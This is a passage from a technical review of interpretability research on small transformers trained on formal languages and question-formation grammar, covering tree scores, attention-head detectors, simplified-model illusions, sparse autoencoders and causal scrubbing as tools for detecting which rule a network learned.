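3. Subtract this total from the average total for random trees. The higher the result, the more tree-like the computation.

The tree score can be computed from ordinary sentences, so it could in principle detect misgeneralization without inputs that distinguish the two rules. Murty and colleagues compared the shallowest models, the deepest ones that ever succeeded, and those of the best depth. The models of the best depth had the highest tree scores on both sentence tasks. Two other candidate measures, the size of the weights and how narrowly the network focuses its attention, were instead highest in shallow models that never learned the hierarchical rule.

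This is evidence about which depth works best, but it doesn't show that the score can identify which of ten models with the same depth learned MOVE-MAIN, as a detector must. The trees are even less informative. In all the models, including those that failed on distinguishing sentences, the trees came to resemble the correct grammatical trees at least as closely as a baseline that always branches to the right. A network can apparently group words in roughly the correct way and still move the wrong auxiliary.

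The measure comes from *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (2022), by the same four researchers. On two of the study's three data sets, success on unfamiliar combinations correlated more strongly with tree scores than with ordinary test accuracy, so the measure carries some information that a test score lacks.

### Both rules inside one network

Ahuja and colleagues found a more direct reason why internal structure can be misleading. After 15,000 training steps, a transformer with 48 attention heads got 30% of distinguishing sentences right. Without changing its weights, they searched for subsets of heads that would follow a given rule when the other heads were switched off. One subset scored 100% on distinguishing sentences. Another scored 0% on them and 100% on ordinary sentences, as MOVE-FIRST predicts. They could find both kinds of subset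 for most of training, even as the whole network moved towards MOVE-MAIN.

With 48 heads there are about 280 trillion subsets of heads, so the search might create the rules it finds. Ahuja and colleagues ran two controls to test this. In networks with random weights, the search found neither rule. The second control is more convincing because it used competent networks, whose training data included 10,000 extra examples that only MOVE-MAIN fits. The search never found a MOVE-FIRST subset in these networks, even after they tried 128 settings. The finding is limited, because the search usually failed for both rules in models with only one head per layer.

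The network that was right only 30% of the time contained a perfect implementation of MOVE-MAIN, so finding a mechanism for the intended rule is not enough to show that a network follows it. The search is also of little use as a detector because it needs 100 distinguishing sentences.

### How the copied sentences decide the rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that which rule a network learns depends heavily on the sentences it only has to copy. They kept the question examples fixed and trained transformers with 50 seeds on each data set. The two types of copied sentence that matter are centre-embedded sentences, where a relative clause interrupts the main clause ("My dog who doesn't sing does dance"), and right-branching sentences, where the clause comes at the end ("My dog does like the ravens that do dance").

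None of the 50 seeds learned MOVE-MAIN without centre-embedded copies. Most learned it when all the copies were centre-embedded, but replacing 1% of them with right-branching sentences made this much less likely. Models trained on 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded copies consistently scored 0% on distinguishing sentences. When Qin and colleagues removed the centre-embedded copies, the score rose to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, because the models had gone from reliably applying the wrong rule to applying no rule. Their accuracy on ordinary questions was 100% in both cases.

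The variety of the copied sentences matters too. Qin and colleagues counted the different grammatical structures among centre-embedded copies. Training reliably led to MOVE-MAIN with at least 50 structures, gave unstable outcomes with 5 to 20, and led to memorization with fewer than 5. Models trained on a single structure applied MOVE-MAIN to sentences with that or a similar structure, but guessed on very different ones. An experimenter who tested these models only on familiar structures would wrongly conclude that they had learned the intended rule.

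Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested whether evidence for the hierarchical agreement rule carries over from one language to another. They trained small language models first on Wikipedia text in one language, then on English text with the sentences that favour this rule removed. Including such sentences in the first stage raised accuracy on a test of English agreement by 5.5 percentage points when that stage was in English, but by only 1.7 points when it was in German and 0.5 when it was in Japanese. The transfer failed even from English to English when the two stages shared no vocabulary.

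Models can also change their rule repeatedly during training. On the original data, accuracy on distinguishing sentences first fell to 0% in every run, after the training loss had levelled off. It then rose, but in many runs it swung widely between checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, so a run that alternated between 20% and 80% would score 0.6. Across five mixes of the two types of copied sentence, the stable runs all ended at 0% or 100%. Accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed steady, so the swings could not be detected from it.

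These results are hard to reconcile with a simple account of why models learn one rule rather than the other. Ahuja and colleagues argue that language models favour the hierarchical rule because a hierarchical grammar often explains the data more simply than a linear one, once the length of the description needed for whole sentences is counted. Qin and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why models learn the rule late, or why models trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different rules.

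### A head that attends to the main auxiliary

Li and colleagues used Qin and colleagues' procedure to train their 79 six-layer models, each with about 19 million parameters and perfect accuracy on ordinary sentences. For every head in the first three layers, they measured the attention from the marker that signals a question to the main auxiliary. The model outputs its first word at this marker. The detector predicts that a model follows MOVE-MAIN if, in at least one of these heads, this attention exceeds 0.2 on at least 80% of ordinary sentences.

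The detector has a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85, counting a model as hierarchical if its accuracy on distinguishing sentences is above 50%. Since 59 models have a qualifying head, the counts must be roughly these:

| | Hierarchical | Not hierarchical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 53 | 26 | 79 |

About 67% of the models are hierarchical, so always predicting MOVE-MAIN would already give a precision of 0.67. A test for misgeneralization that flags the 20 models without the head finds 12 of the 26 models that did not learn the intended rule and wrongly flags 8 that did.

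The AUROC is 0.76, close to the 0.73 for bracket models from unseen training settings. General attention statistics, which don't require knowing which auxiliary matters, reach 0.72. A yes-or-no detector with the counts in the table would score only about 0.66. The 0.76 is probably higher because Li and colleagues calculated it for a different target, whether a model belongs to the cluster of clearly hierarchical ones.

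A weakness of the pattern is that it also matches a head that only looks for the first auxiliary, because the main auxiliary is the first auxiliary in every ordinary question. A model that follows MOVE-FIRST would be expected to contain such a head, which may be why about 14 of them do. The bracket detector did not have this problem, since a network that only counts doesn't need to track where the depth falls below zero. It is somewhat surprising that the head predicts the rule at all, but the result doesn't depend on the exact cut-offs, as models with the head remained more hierarchical on average when Li and colleagues varied the attention threshold from 0.025 to 0.40.

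Some of the errors may also come from the labels. Li and colleagues labeled each model by its accuracy at step 300,000. If that accuracy was still fluctuating, the model might have been on the other side of the 50% line at an earlier checkpoint.

Disabling the heads barely changed accuracy. Replacing their attention with its average pattern raised accuracy on sentences that distinguish the two rules by 0.2 percentage points on average, and flattening it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Neither effect was statistically significant, and all 59 models kept perfect accuracy on ordinary sentences. Unlike some of the bracket models, these models did not become more hierarchical without their predictive heads.

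### Prompts that break one of two rules

Experimenters can also test a model that generates text by giving it the start of a string that already breaks a rule and seeing how it continues. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry et al., 2024) trained networks on languages that each combine two rules. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first, as in `aaabbb`. The prompt `bbaab` has already broken the order rule, but adding an `a` would still make the numbers equal. If the network does this, it has followed the equal-numbers rule even though the order rule was already broken.

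The table gives the share of broken prompts that each network completed with equal numbers of each letter. The second language adds c's after the b's and requires equal numbers of all three letters. All four networks followed both rules perfectly on ordinary prompts.

| Network | a's, then b's | a's, then b's, then c's |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 66% | 19% |
| xLSTM (a newer version of the LSTM) | 44% | 12% |
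| LSTM | 38% | 7% |
| Mamba (a state-space model) | 30% | 10% |
| Random symbols | 15% | 0.3% |

The scores for the first language make the weaker networks look better than they are. Its 251 broken prompts have eight symbols each, and 69 already contain four a's and four b's. A network that ended every string immediately would score 27%, so Mamba's 30% is little evidence that it kept the rule. In the second language, the prompts have five symbols, which can't be divided equally among three letters, so ending the string immediately never works.

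The transformer also did well on a language with two types of bracket. In 98% of prompts that broke the nesting rule for one type, it still nested the other type correctly. It failed on languages that require an even number of a's, but it had not learned them, so this was a lack of competence and not misgeneralization.

All these figures are probably too high for the finished networks, because Mészáros and colleagues report the best accuracy each network reached at any point in training, averaged over five seeds, and accuracy on unfamiliar inputs can swing widely. The ranking also depends on how the networks pick the next symbol. The transformer did best overall when the networks always chose the most probable symbol, but the LSTM seemed to do best when they drew symbols at random according to their probabilities.

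Unlike the distinguishing sentences, these prompts have no correct continuation. Any string that begins with `bba` is outside the language, so the intended rule doesn't favour one ending over another. Mészáros and colleagues regard it as desirable for a model to keep following the unbroken rule. They propose a theory of an ideal learner that gives more weight to simpler explanations of the training data. This ideal is impossible to compute, but they found a similar preference for simplicity in a transformer trained on the first language. The transformer first learned to put a's before b's, and later learned to make their numbers equal.

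## Attention maps, simplified copies and sparse features of bracket models

Li and colleagues judged their attention detectors by how well one internal sign predicted behaviour across many networks. Interpretability researchers more often study a single network and infer what it computes from its attention maps, a simplified copy of it, or features extracted from its activations. Bracket languages are good for testing such inferences because the experimenter knows what any correct solution must track.

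Unlike Li and colleagues' classifiers, most of the networks below read the beginning of a valid string with several types of bracket and predict the next symbol. After `([]`, the only closing bracket allowed is `)`, because `[` is already closed. To get this right, a network has to identify the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which counting alone can't do once there are two types. An obvious solution is for an attention head to attend directly to that bracket. Earlier studies had found heads with this "stack-like" pattern, which made it seem like a sign that a network had learned the language.

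### Solving brackets with almost any attention

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a correct network doesn't need stack-like attention. They analysed two-layer transformers for brackets nested to a fixed maximum depth. The first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. The second layer adds up one vector from each bracket so far, weighted by attention. A normalization step discards the length of the sum, and a feed-forward network turns the remaining direction into a prediction.

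The simplest solution pays equal attention to everything. Let each opening bracket contribute a vector specific to its type and depth, and let its partner contribute the same vector with the opposite sign. For `([]` the contributions are:

| Symbol | Pair it belongs to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | round, depth 1 | +r |
| `[` | square, depth 2 | +s |
| `]` | square, depth 2 | −s |

The sum is r, so the feed-forward network can detect that a round bracket is open and that `)` may come next. The transformer's attention map would be completely flat. Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer with uniform attention can generate these languages at any length without position information, but it needs a start marker to distinguish a prefix from the same prefix written twice. The networks they trained with attention fixed to be uniform exceeded 99% accuracy.

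Attention can also be uneven. Let w(o, q) and w(c, q) be the attention that a later position q pays to an opening bracket o and to its partner c, and let v(o) and v(c) be the vectors that the two brackets contribute. The pair cancels out if

w(o, q) v(o) + w(c, q) v(c) = 0.

The vectors don't depend on q, so this can hold for every q only if the ratio of w(o, q) to w(c, q) is always the same. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It links the attention on each bracket to the attention on its partner, but it barely restricts how attention is divided between different pairs. A network could put most of its attention on pairs that closed long ago and still predict perfectly.

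Under mild assumptions, the balance condition is necessary for the best possible predictions at every length. It is also sufficient, given suitable first-layer outputs and a large enough feed-forward network. The proof that it is necessary resembles the pumping lemma from automata theory. According to that lemma, a finite automaton that reads a long enough string must return to a state it has already visited, so one can repeat the stretch in between any number of times without changing the verdict. The argument for transformers runs as follows:

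1. Take a prefix that ends in a closing bracket and still has an open bracket. Call the sum of its contributions s.
2. Insert β copies of a matched pair. The correct next closing bracket stays the same.
3. Suppose that the pair doesn't cancel but leaves a remainder r. The sum is now s + βr.
4. Normalization keeps only the direction of the sum, and as β grows this direction approaches that of r, whatever s was.
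5. Two prefixes with different open brackets therefore end up with the same prediction, which must be wrong for at least one of them. So r has to be zero.

Real training strings have a maximum length, so Wen and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If a network is close enough to optimal on strings of length N, the remainder from any pair is at most a constant divided by N, relative to the size of the whole sum. Both results apply to a transformer with a slightly unusual order of operations. In the standard order, a similar condition is still necessary, but it no longer guarantees correct predictions at unlimited length, because attention's contribution fades as the string grows.

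### How much trained networks differ

To test whether training finds strange solutions, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 symbols, with two types of bracket nested at most four deep. All the networks predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most did not have stack-like attention. Their attention patterns changed with the learning rate, the position encoding and the random starting weights.

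To measure the variation, they compared the second-layer attention maps of pairs of networks on the string `[[[[]]]](((())))`. They squared the difference between corresponding attention weights and added up the squares. The averages below come from 40 sets of starting weights for each design:

| Attention maps compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Standard networks with position encoding | 2.20 |
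| Standard networks without position encoding | 2.27 |
| Networks whose first layer passes on only type and depth | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated maps | 2.85 |

The standard networks' attention maps differ from one another almost as much as random maps do. Much of this variation disappears when the first layer is fixed, even though the theorem allows many solutions in that case too.

Attention maps from two trained networks can differ more than two random maps do. Random maps spread attention thinly, so any two of them are fairly similar, whereas two networks that each concentrate on a single but different position can differ by 2 at every position in the string. In further experiments with a modified design, the average difference between networks was 5.1 to 9.3 in the second layer and about 24 to 26 in the third, compared with 3.3 for random maps. The first-layer maps were reproducible, with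 an average difference of at most 0.23, but they were uninformative because nearly all the networks attended almost uniformly there. The maps in the later layers had more structure.

Attention that looks meaningful can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy bracket strings, which it did with more than 96% accuracy. In one layer, it attended only to closing brackets. Copying doesn't require checking which brackets have closed, although that attention map might suggest the network was doing so. A transformer can pass each symbol to the output through its residual connections, which carry a position's own numbers from layer to layer, without using what attention adds.

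### What one head or one matrix leaves undecided

Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for the network's weights. Any transformer can be closely approximated by pruning a sufficiently large transformer with random weights, that is, by setting some of those weights to zero. The large transformer has four times as many layers, so the pruning can choose which layers carry out the computation. As a result, for almost any single weight matrix in the large transformer, there are two pruned versions that share this matrix exactly but approximate different transformers. In principle, one could check nesting while the other only counts.

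These results rule out inferring a network's rule from one attention head or one weight matrix on its own. The rule might still be worked out from the whole network, and Wen and colleagues say explicitly that a detailed account of how a particular network's parts work together remains possible. The results are also compatible with statistics over many networks, such as those for violation-tracking heads, because a theorem about which networks can exist doesn't determine which ones training usually produces. Such heads can be a reliable sign for most trained networks despite possible exceptions. The theorem helps explain why a detector based on them would miss some good networks, since a network can handle nesting without any head whose attention shows it.

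Wen and colleagues did not test whether attention maps could be used to detect a near-miss rule. They had no set of networks labelled by the rule each one follows, so their experiments give no rate of misses or false alarms. Their closest test used strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times as long as those in training. Networks that were nearly perfect on ordinary strings did much worse on these.

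For networks with the restricted first layer, they then measured how far each departed from the balance condition by averaging the remainder left by a matched pair, relative to the size of the whole sum. Networks with larger departures tended to be less accurate on long strings. Unlike an attention map, this measure combines the first layer's outputs with several of the second layer's weight matrices, and it predicts behaviour outside the training distribution, which a detector of misgeneralization should do.

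Wen and colleagues also used the balance condition to design a training penalty for predictions that change when a block of matched brackets is placed in front of the string. The penalty reduced departures from balance and improved accuracy on long strings. When they repeated the experiment with incomplete strings as training data, the penalty still helped, but the departure from balance no longer predicted which networks would do well.

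The measure is also limited as a detector because calculating it requires knowing the intended rule well enough to specify which contributions should cancel. In addition, Wen and colleagues did not check whether the networks that failed on long strings were following another rule or merely failing to track the brackets.

### Simplified copies that match on familiar strings

An alternative to looking at raw attention is to simplify a head until a person can understand it. Each position in a transformer produces a query and a key, both lists of numbers, and attention from one position to another depends on how well the first one's query matches the second one's key. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested three common ways of simplifying this step:

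- **Dimension reduction.** Collect the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, find the few directions along which they vary most, and discard everything else.
- **Clustering.** Sort the same keys and queries into groups, and replace each new one with the centre of the nearest group.
- **One-hot attention.** Give all the attention to the position with the highest score.

The rest of the network stays the same, so the simplified copy still makes predictions. One can measure the quality of the simplification by comparing these predictions with the original's on any string.

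The original networks had two layers with one head each, and learned from 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. Simplified views of them suggested a neat algorithm. The first layer attends broadly to work out the depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer and tested it on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners. They grouped the test strings by structure, meaning the pattern of opening and closing brackets regardless of type:

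| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Copy with four dimensions | Copy with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures that occurred in training | 100% | makes the same prediction nearly 100% of the time | faithful |
| New structures | nearly 100% | deviates considerably | faithful |
| Deeper nesting than in training | about 75% | also less faithful | slightly more accurate than the original |

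Clustering, like dimension reduction, made the network seem to generalize worse than it does, while one-hot attention made it seem to generalize better.

Almost all the fresh strings that Friedman and colleagues drew from the source of the training data had new structures, since even 28 brackets can form about 2.7 million balanced patterns. Their results for these strings were nearly identical to those for long strings with new structures. The unusual strings are therefore the short ones, of at most 30 symbols, on which the four-dimensional copy looked perfect. Checking the copy on fresh strings from the training source would have revealed the problem. Strictly speaking, only the deeper strings are outside the training distribution.

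The copies failed because they dropped directions that vary less but still matter. One of the strongest patterns in the keys and queries was whether the depth is odd or even, which is a useful cue because an even number of symbols always lies between a bracket and its partner. The simplified copies kept this cue but lost some of the finer distinctions, such as between depth 4 and depth 6, so they often attended to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. Short strings probably have too few wrong candidates for this to matter.

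Friedman and colleagues compared the original model's mistakes on deeply nested strings with those of an eight-dimensional copy. At shallower depths, both tended to attend two levels too high or too low. Beyond depth ten, the maximum in training, their mistakes diverged. The original seems to represent great depths partly along directions in which the training strings hardly vary, and dimension reduction discards those directions. Fitting the copy to deeper strings might therefore help, but that requires knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar string will matter.

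One-hot attention fails for a different reason. On deeply nested strings, the original model often gives the correct bracket the most attention but gives other brackets enough to spoil the prediction. The one-hot copy ignores those other brackets. A researcher who checked only which bracket gets the most attention would conclude that the head handles deep nesting better than it does. More data would not fix this, because the one-hot simplification doesn't depend on data.

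In a search for wrong rules, a reduced or clustered copy could raise a false alarm about a sound network, while a one-hot copy could hide a real fault. Friedman and colleagues did not test for either error in networks that follow rival rules. The training language allowed only ten levels of nesting, so it's also debatable whether 75% accuracy on deeper strings breaks the intended rule, though it does if the experimenter meant nesting to be unlimited.

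Checking a simplified copy on unfamiliar strings requires running the original model on them too, so the copy isn't needed to detect failures. The copy can still suggest where to look for failures or help explain them once found.

The same problem appeared in some tests outside formal languages. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The drop was greatest for predictions that depend on a precise earlier position, such as closing brackets and repeated words. Simplifying one head cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. That head appears to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next.

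However, simplification caused no noticeable extra loss on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. On a task of translating short commands into actions, simplification did no extra harm when the commands combined a familiar verb in new ways, and only a little when they were longer than in training. All these tests simplified one component at a time, and simplifying a whole network could produce larger errors.

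### Sparse autoencoders and the features they find

Attention maps and simplified copies both require a researcher to decide which head to examine. A sparse autoencoder is meant to list everything that a layer represents without any such choice. It is a small second network that learns to reproduce the activations of the first. Given a list of activations x, it computes a longer list z and tries to rebuild x from it:

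z = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

Here σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Training also forces most entries of z to be zero for any input, either by penalizing their total size (an L1 penalty) or by keeping only the k largest (top-k). Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, will then stand for a single concept. They have used the method widely on large language models, where nobody knows the full list of concepts to expect.

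Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, tested the method on languages whose important quantities are known. They trained a two-layer transformer on each of three languages, and then trained many autoencoders on the output of its first layer. More than 99% of the strings that the transformers generated were valid. The languages were:

- balanced brackets of two types,
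- arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its one, two or three arguments,
- a small fragment of English with ten words for each part of speech.

Generating a valid arithmetic expression only requires tracking how many more expressions are needed. This count starts at 1. An operator with n arguments adds n − 1 to it, and a digit subtracts 1. In `bin 4 un 7`, where `bin` takes two arguments and `un` takes one, the count goes from 1 to 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the string is complete when it reaches 0.

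Menon and colleagues inspected the latents by hand, proposed an explanation for each promising one, and calculated the correlation between the explanation and the latent's activity:

| Language | The latent is active on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | symbols at depth 11 or more | 0.92 |
| Brackets | positions where no bracket of the first type is open | 0.93 |
| Brackets | positions where no bracket of the second type is open | 0.81 |
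| Expressions | symbols after which exactly one more expression is needed | 0.97 |
| English | adjectives | 0.99 |
| English | adverbs | 1.00 |
| English | conjunctions | 0.93 |

Another latent took matching values on an opening bracket and its partner. One would expect a correct solution to track these quantities, so the method found sensible features without supervision.

Success depended heavily on how they trained the autoencoder. To measure this, Menon and colleagues replaced the transformer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and counted how many of the generated strings were still valid. They tried four ways of normalizing the numbers, and averaged the results over autoencoders of different sizes and degrees of sparsity:

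| Method and normalization | Brackets | Expressions | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, none | 49% | 99.9% | 92% |
| Top-k, inputs | 50% | 99.8% | 81% |
| Top-k, inputs and decoder | 3% | 69% | 50% |
| Top-k, inputs and reconstructions | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% |
| L1 penalty, best of the four | 0.01% | 33% | 1% |

Brackets were the hardest of the three languages. Even with the best settings, the reconstruction made about half of the strings invalid on average, so it must often have left out something the transformer needs to balance its brackets. Menon and colleagues therefore looked for features only in autoencoders that reconstructed the activations well.

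### Features that can be changed without effect

A latent may be active at the right moments without the network using it. To test whether the transformer used a latent, Menon and colleagues fixed that one at a chosen value while the transformer generated text, and left the others alone. If the latent for "exactly one more expression needed" controls when the transformer stops, fixing it at a high value should make the transformer finish too early or too late.

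Fixing the latent had no such effect. The paper shows four unfinished expressions, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions to be complete. The transformer always generated exactly the number needed, whether the latent was fixed at its largest observed size, at zero, or at the negative of that size. Setting the adjective latent to 11 different values did not visibly change the mix of parts of speech or the share of grammatical sentences, and latents for other parts of speech gave similar results. So essentially none of the interventions reported for ordinary autoencoders changed the measured properties of the output. The paper reports no interventions on the bracket latents.

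The result shows that a correlation of 0.97 is not enough to identify the part of the activations that the transformer relies on. The transformer must still use the count or something equivalent, or it could not complete expressions correctly. Other latents may carry the same information, in which case the transformer could still use them when one latent is fixed.

*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* takes a more direct approach.

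In this 2026 paper, researchers train a probe to read nesting depth from a transformer's hidden states, then, while the transformer runs, remove the component that the probe uses. They present the result as evidence that the transformer depends on this component. A probe trained on depth itself may capture more of the relevant information than a single latent that only marks whether depth has passed some level.

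Menon and colleagues also tried to make autoencoders find features that matter to the output. Their method takes the latents l₁ of one symbol and the latents l₂ of the most similar symbol in the same string, and blends them in a random proportion λ. If g is the function that turns latents into the transformer's predictions, an extra training penalty measures the difference between

g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂).

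A low penalty means that blending the latents has the same effect as blending the predictions, so a small change in a latent has a predictable result.

For English, this worked for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. Raising the adjective latents, for example, made nouns more common, as expected in a grammar where only nouns can follow adjectives. But once the mix of words shifted noticeably, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply.

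The new autoencoders found no interpretable features for brackets and arithmetic expressions, the two languages that most resemble the tasks used to study near-miss rules. Menon and colleagues suggest that the penalty favours features with a nearly linear effect on the output, which mostly act through the transformer's feed-forward part. What may follow an adjective is the same everywhere in a sentence, so the model can predict it without attention, but it needs attention to track open brackets or unfinished expressions.

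### The design of the autoencoder decides what it can find

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains some of this sensitivity by showing that each autoencoder design suits concepts with a particular shape. In the common ReLU and JumpReLU designs, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. The top-k design uses the same number of latents for every input, although some concepts take up many more dimensions than others. Hindupur and colleagues built a fourth design, SpaDE, whose latents respond to activations near a stored point. SpaDE can also use more latents for some inputs than for others.

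They first confirmed these limits on artificial clusters of points. For a cluster that a flat boundary could not isolate, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had F1 scores of at most 0.5, while SpaDE's best latents scored 1. The top-k design explained at least 80% of the variation within a cluster only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

They then compared all four designs on transformers trained on Menon and colleagues' English grammar. The activations formed a cluster for each part of speech, and these clusters had different numbers of dimensions. SpaDE's best latents identified the parts of speech perfectly. The ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower and did best at a different level of sparsity for each part of speech. The top-k design likewise needed different values of k for different parts of speech. In every design except SpaDE, some latents for different parts of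 speech tended to be active together.

Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE for clusters of this kind and don't present it as the best design in general. It can split one concept into several overly narrow ones. Their scores on the grammar measure only how well the latents match the parts of speech, not whether the transformer uses those latents.

A sparse autoencoder can miss a feature that the network represents. A detector that flags a network as having learned the wrong rule whenever a certain feature is missing could therefore give different results for the same network, depending on the autoencoder design.

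Finding a feature also would not show which rule a classifier uses. For example, the latent for great depth could appear both in a bracket classifier that only counts and in one that checks nesting, because both need to track depth. A feature that becomes active once the depth has fallen below zero, as it does after the third symbol of `())(`, would be more informative. Menon and colleagues' transformers could not be expected to have one, because they were trained only on valid strings, in which the depth never falls below zero. Li and colleagues' classifiers were trained on strings with such violations, but a network might represent violations and still classify by counting. Similarly, Ahuja and colleagues found a complete mechanism for the correct grammar rule in a network whose outputs usually broke that rule.

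To test whether sparse autoencoders can detect near-miss rules, someone would have to train them on networks that follow known, different rules and check whether the features predict which rule each network follows. Neither Menon and colleagues nor Hindupur and colleagues did this, so they did not measure precision or recall for this kind of detection.

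## Hand-written explanations tested on a bracket checker and on recursive functions

Wen and colleagues proved that no single attention head or weight matrix can show which rule a network follows, but they left open whether an account of the whole network could. Two groups have written such accounts by hand and tested them in different ways. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, measured how well a network still performed after researchers scrambled everything that was irrelevant according to their explanation. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023), Zhang, Tigges and colleagues used their explanation to predict which inputs a network would get wrong.

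### Two tests inside a bracket checker

Redwood's network is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. It classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Most of its 100,000 training strings were random, and a few were chosen because they were hard for other models. Some random strings, such as `())(`, have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are nested incorrectly, so this training set distinguishes counting from nesting, unlike Li and colleagues' training set. The network is 99.99% accurate on random strings.

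The researchers proposed that it reads each string from right to left. Let p(i) be the share of opening brackets among the symbols from position i to the end. A string is balanced if p(1) is exactly 1/2 and p(i) never exceeds 1/2:

| String | p(i), from the last symbol to the first | Totals equal | Never above 1/2 | Starts with `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2 | yes | yes | yes |
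| `()))` | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 | no | yes | yes |
| `())(` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | yes | no | yes |
| `)(()` | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | yes | no | no |

According to the explanation, a head in the first layer computes p(i) by attending equally to position i and every later position, with opening and closing brackets shifting the result in opposite directions. The feed-forward layers turn p(i) into a pass or a fail. Two later heads, the count heads, carry the result of the equal-totals test to the position where the network produces its output. Another head, the depth head, indicates whether p(i) exceeds 1/2 at any position.

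The count heads also turned out to check that the string starts with `(`. Requiring equal totals and an opening bracket first is the near-miss rule that fits the 18 anomalous one-layer models in Li and colleagues' experiment. In Redwood's network, this rule is only one component, and the depth head supplies the missing check.

### Causal scrubbing step by step

If an explanation is right, many changes to the network's activations should make no difference. Causal scrubbing makes as many of those changes as possible at once:

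1. Write the explanation as a diagram that shows which parts of the network matter, what fact about the string each one computes, and which parts feed into which.
2. Pick a reference string. The network will be scored on the correct label for this string.
3. For each part that supposedly computes some fact, pick another string at random for which that fact is the same, and substitute the part's activations on that string.
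4. For everything the explanation calls irrelevant, substitute activations from a random string.
5. If the explanation also covers how a part gets its information, treat the inputs to that part in the same way, working back towards the start of the network.
6. Let the network finish its computation from this mixture and record the loss, a penalty that is largest for confident wrong answers. Repeat for many reference strings and take the average.

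Suppose the reference string is `(())`, and the explanation is only that the count heads test for equal totals and the depth head tests p(i). The count heads could then receive activations from `)(()`, which has equal totals, and the depth head could receive activations from `()))`, where p(i) never exceeds 1/2. If the explanation is right, the network should still output "balanced", even though neither of these strings is balanced.

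Redwood Research replaces activations with ones from other strings because setting activations to zero or to their average can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. This replacement keeps the activations in their usual range and removes only their dependence on the input string.

The researchers report the result as a share of loss recovered. The original network's loss of 0.0003 counts as 100%, and the loss when its answers are paired with the labels of random strings, 4.30, counts as 0%. Each figure below is an average over 2,000 scrubbed inputs, except for the constant guess, which follows from the 26% of strings that are balanced:

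| Explanation tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count heads test totals, depth head tests p(i) | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Same, but count heads also check the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Same, plus how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Same, plus how the depth head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both of these details together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
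| *Constant guess of 26% "balanced"* | *0.57* | *87%* | *74%* |

The high-level claims scored highest. Adding detail lowers the score because it permits more substitutions (up to 51 different strings for a single verdict in the most detailed version) and small inaccuracies add up.

### What a recovered loss means

The last row of the table makes the others hard to interpret. The researchers later said that their most detailed explanation left the network with a higher loss than a constant guess, and that they should have included this comparison. On their scale, a guess that ignores the string recovers 87% of the loss, and only the version with the first-bracket check recovers clearly more.

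The low baseline is part of the reason. The network is extremely confident, so pairing its answers with random labels produces a huge loss that almost any explanation would improve on. The same confidence makes the scrubbed network look worse than it is, because it stays confident when the substitutions cause wrong answers. Its 82% accuracy is still better than the 74% from calling every string unbalanced. The researchers therefore regard the explanation as meaningful, which seems fair, but "72% recovered" does not mean they understood 72% of the network.

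One author wrote a few months later that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers. A score of 95% would have inclined them to think an explanation was basically correct, but they could not tell from the actual scores whether the explanations were mostly right with minor gaps or too incomplete to be useful. In a later review, the author described the project's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon that line of research.

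A high score can be misleading too. The first explanation recovered 88% although it left out the first-bracket check, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not have detected the omission from that figure. Another explanation rose from 77% to 84% when they made it more specific, but they concluded that the gain was spurious because drawing activations from more separate strings had diluted some stray evidence of imbalance. Errors can also cancel out in the average if scrubbing helps on some strings and hurts on others.

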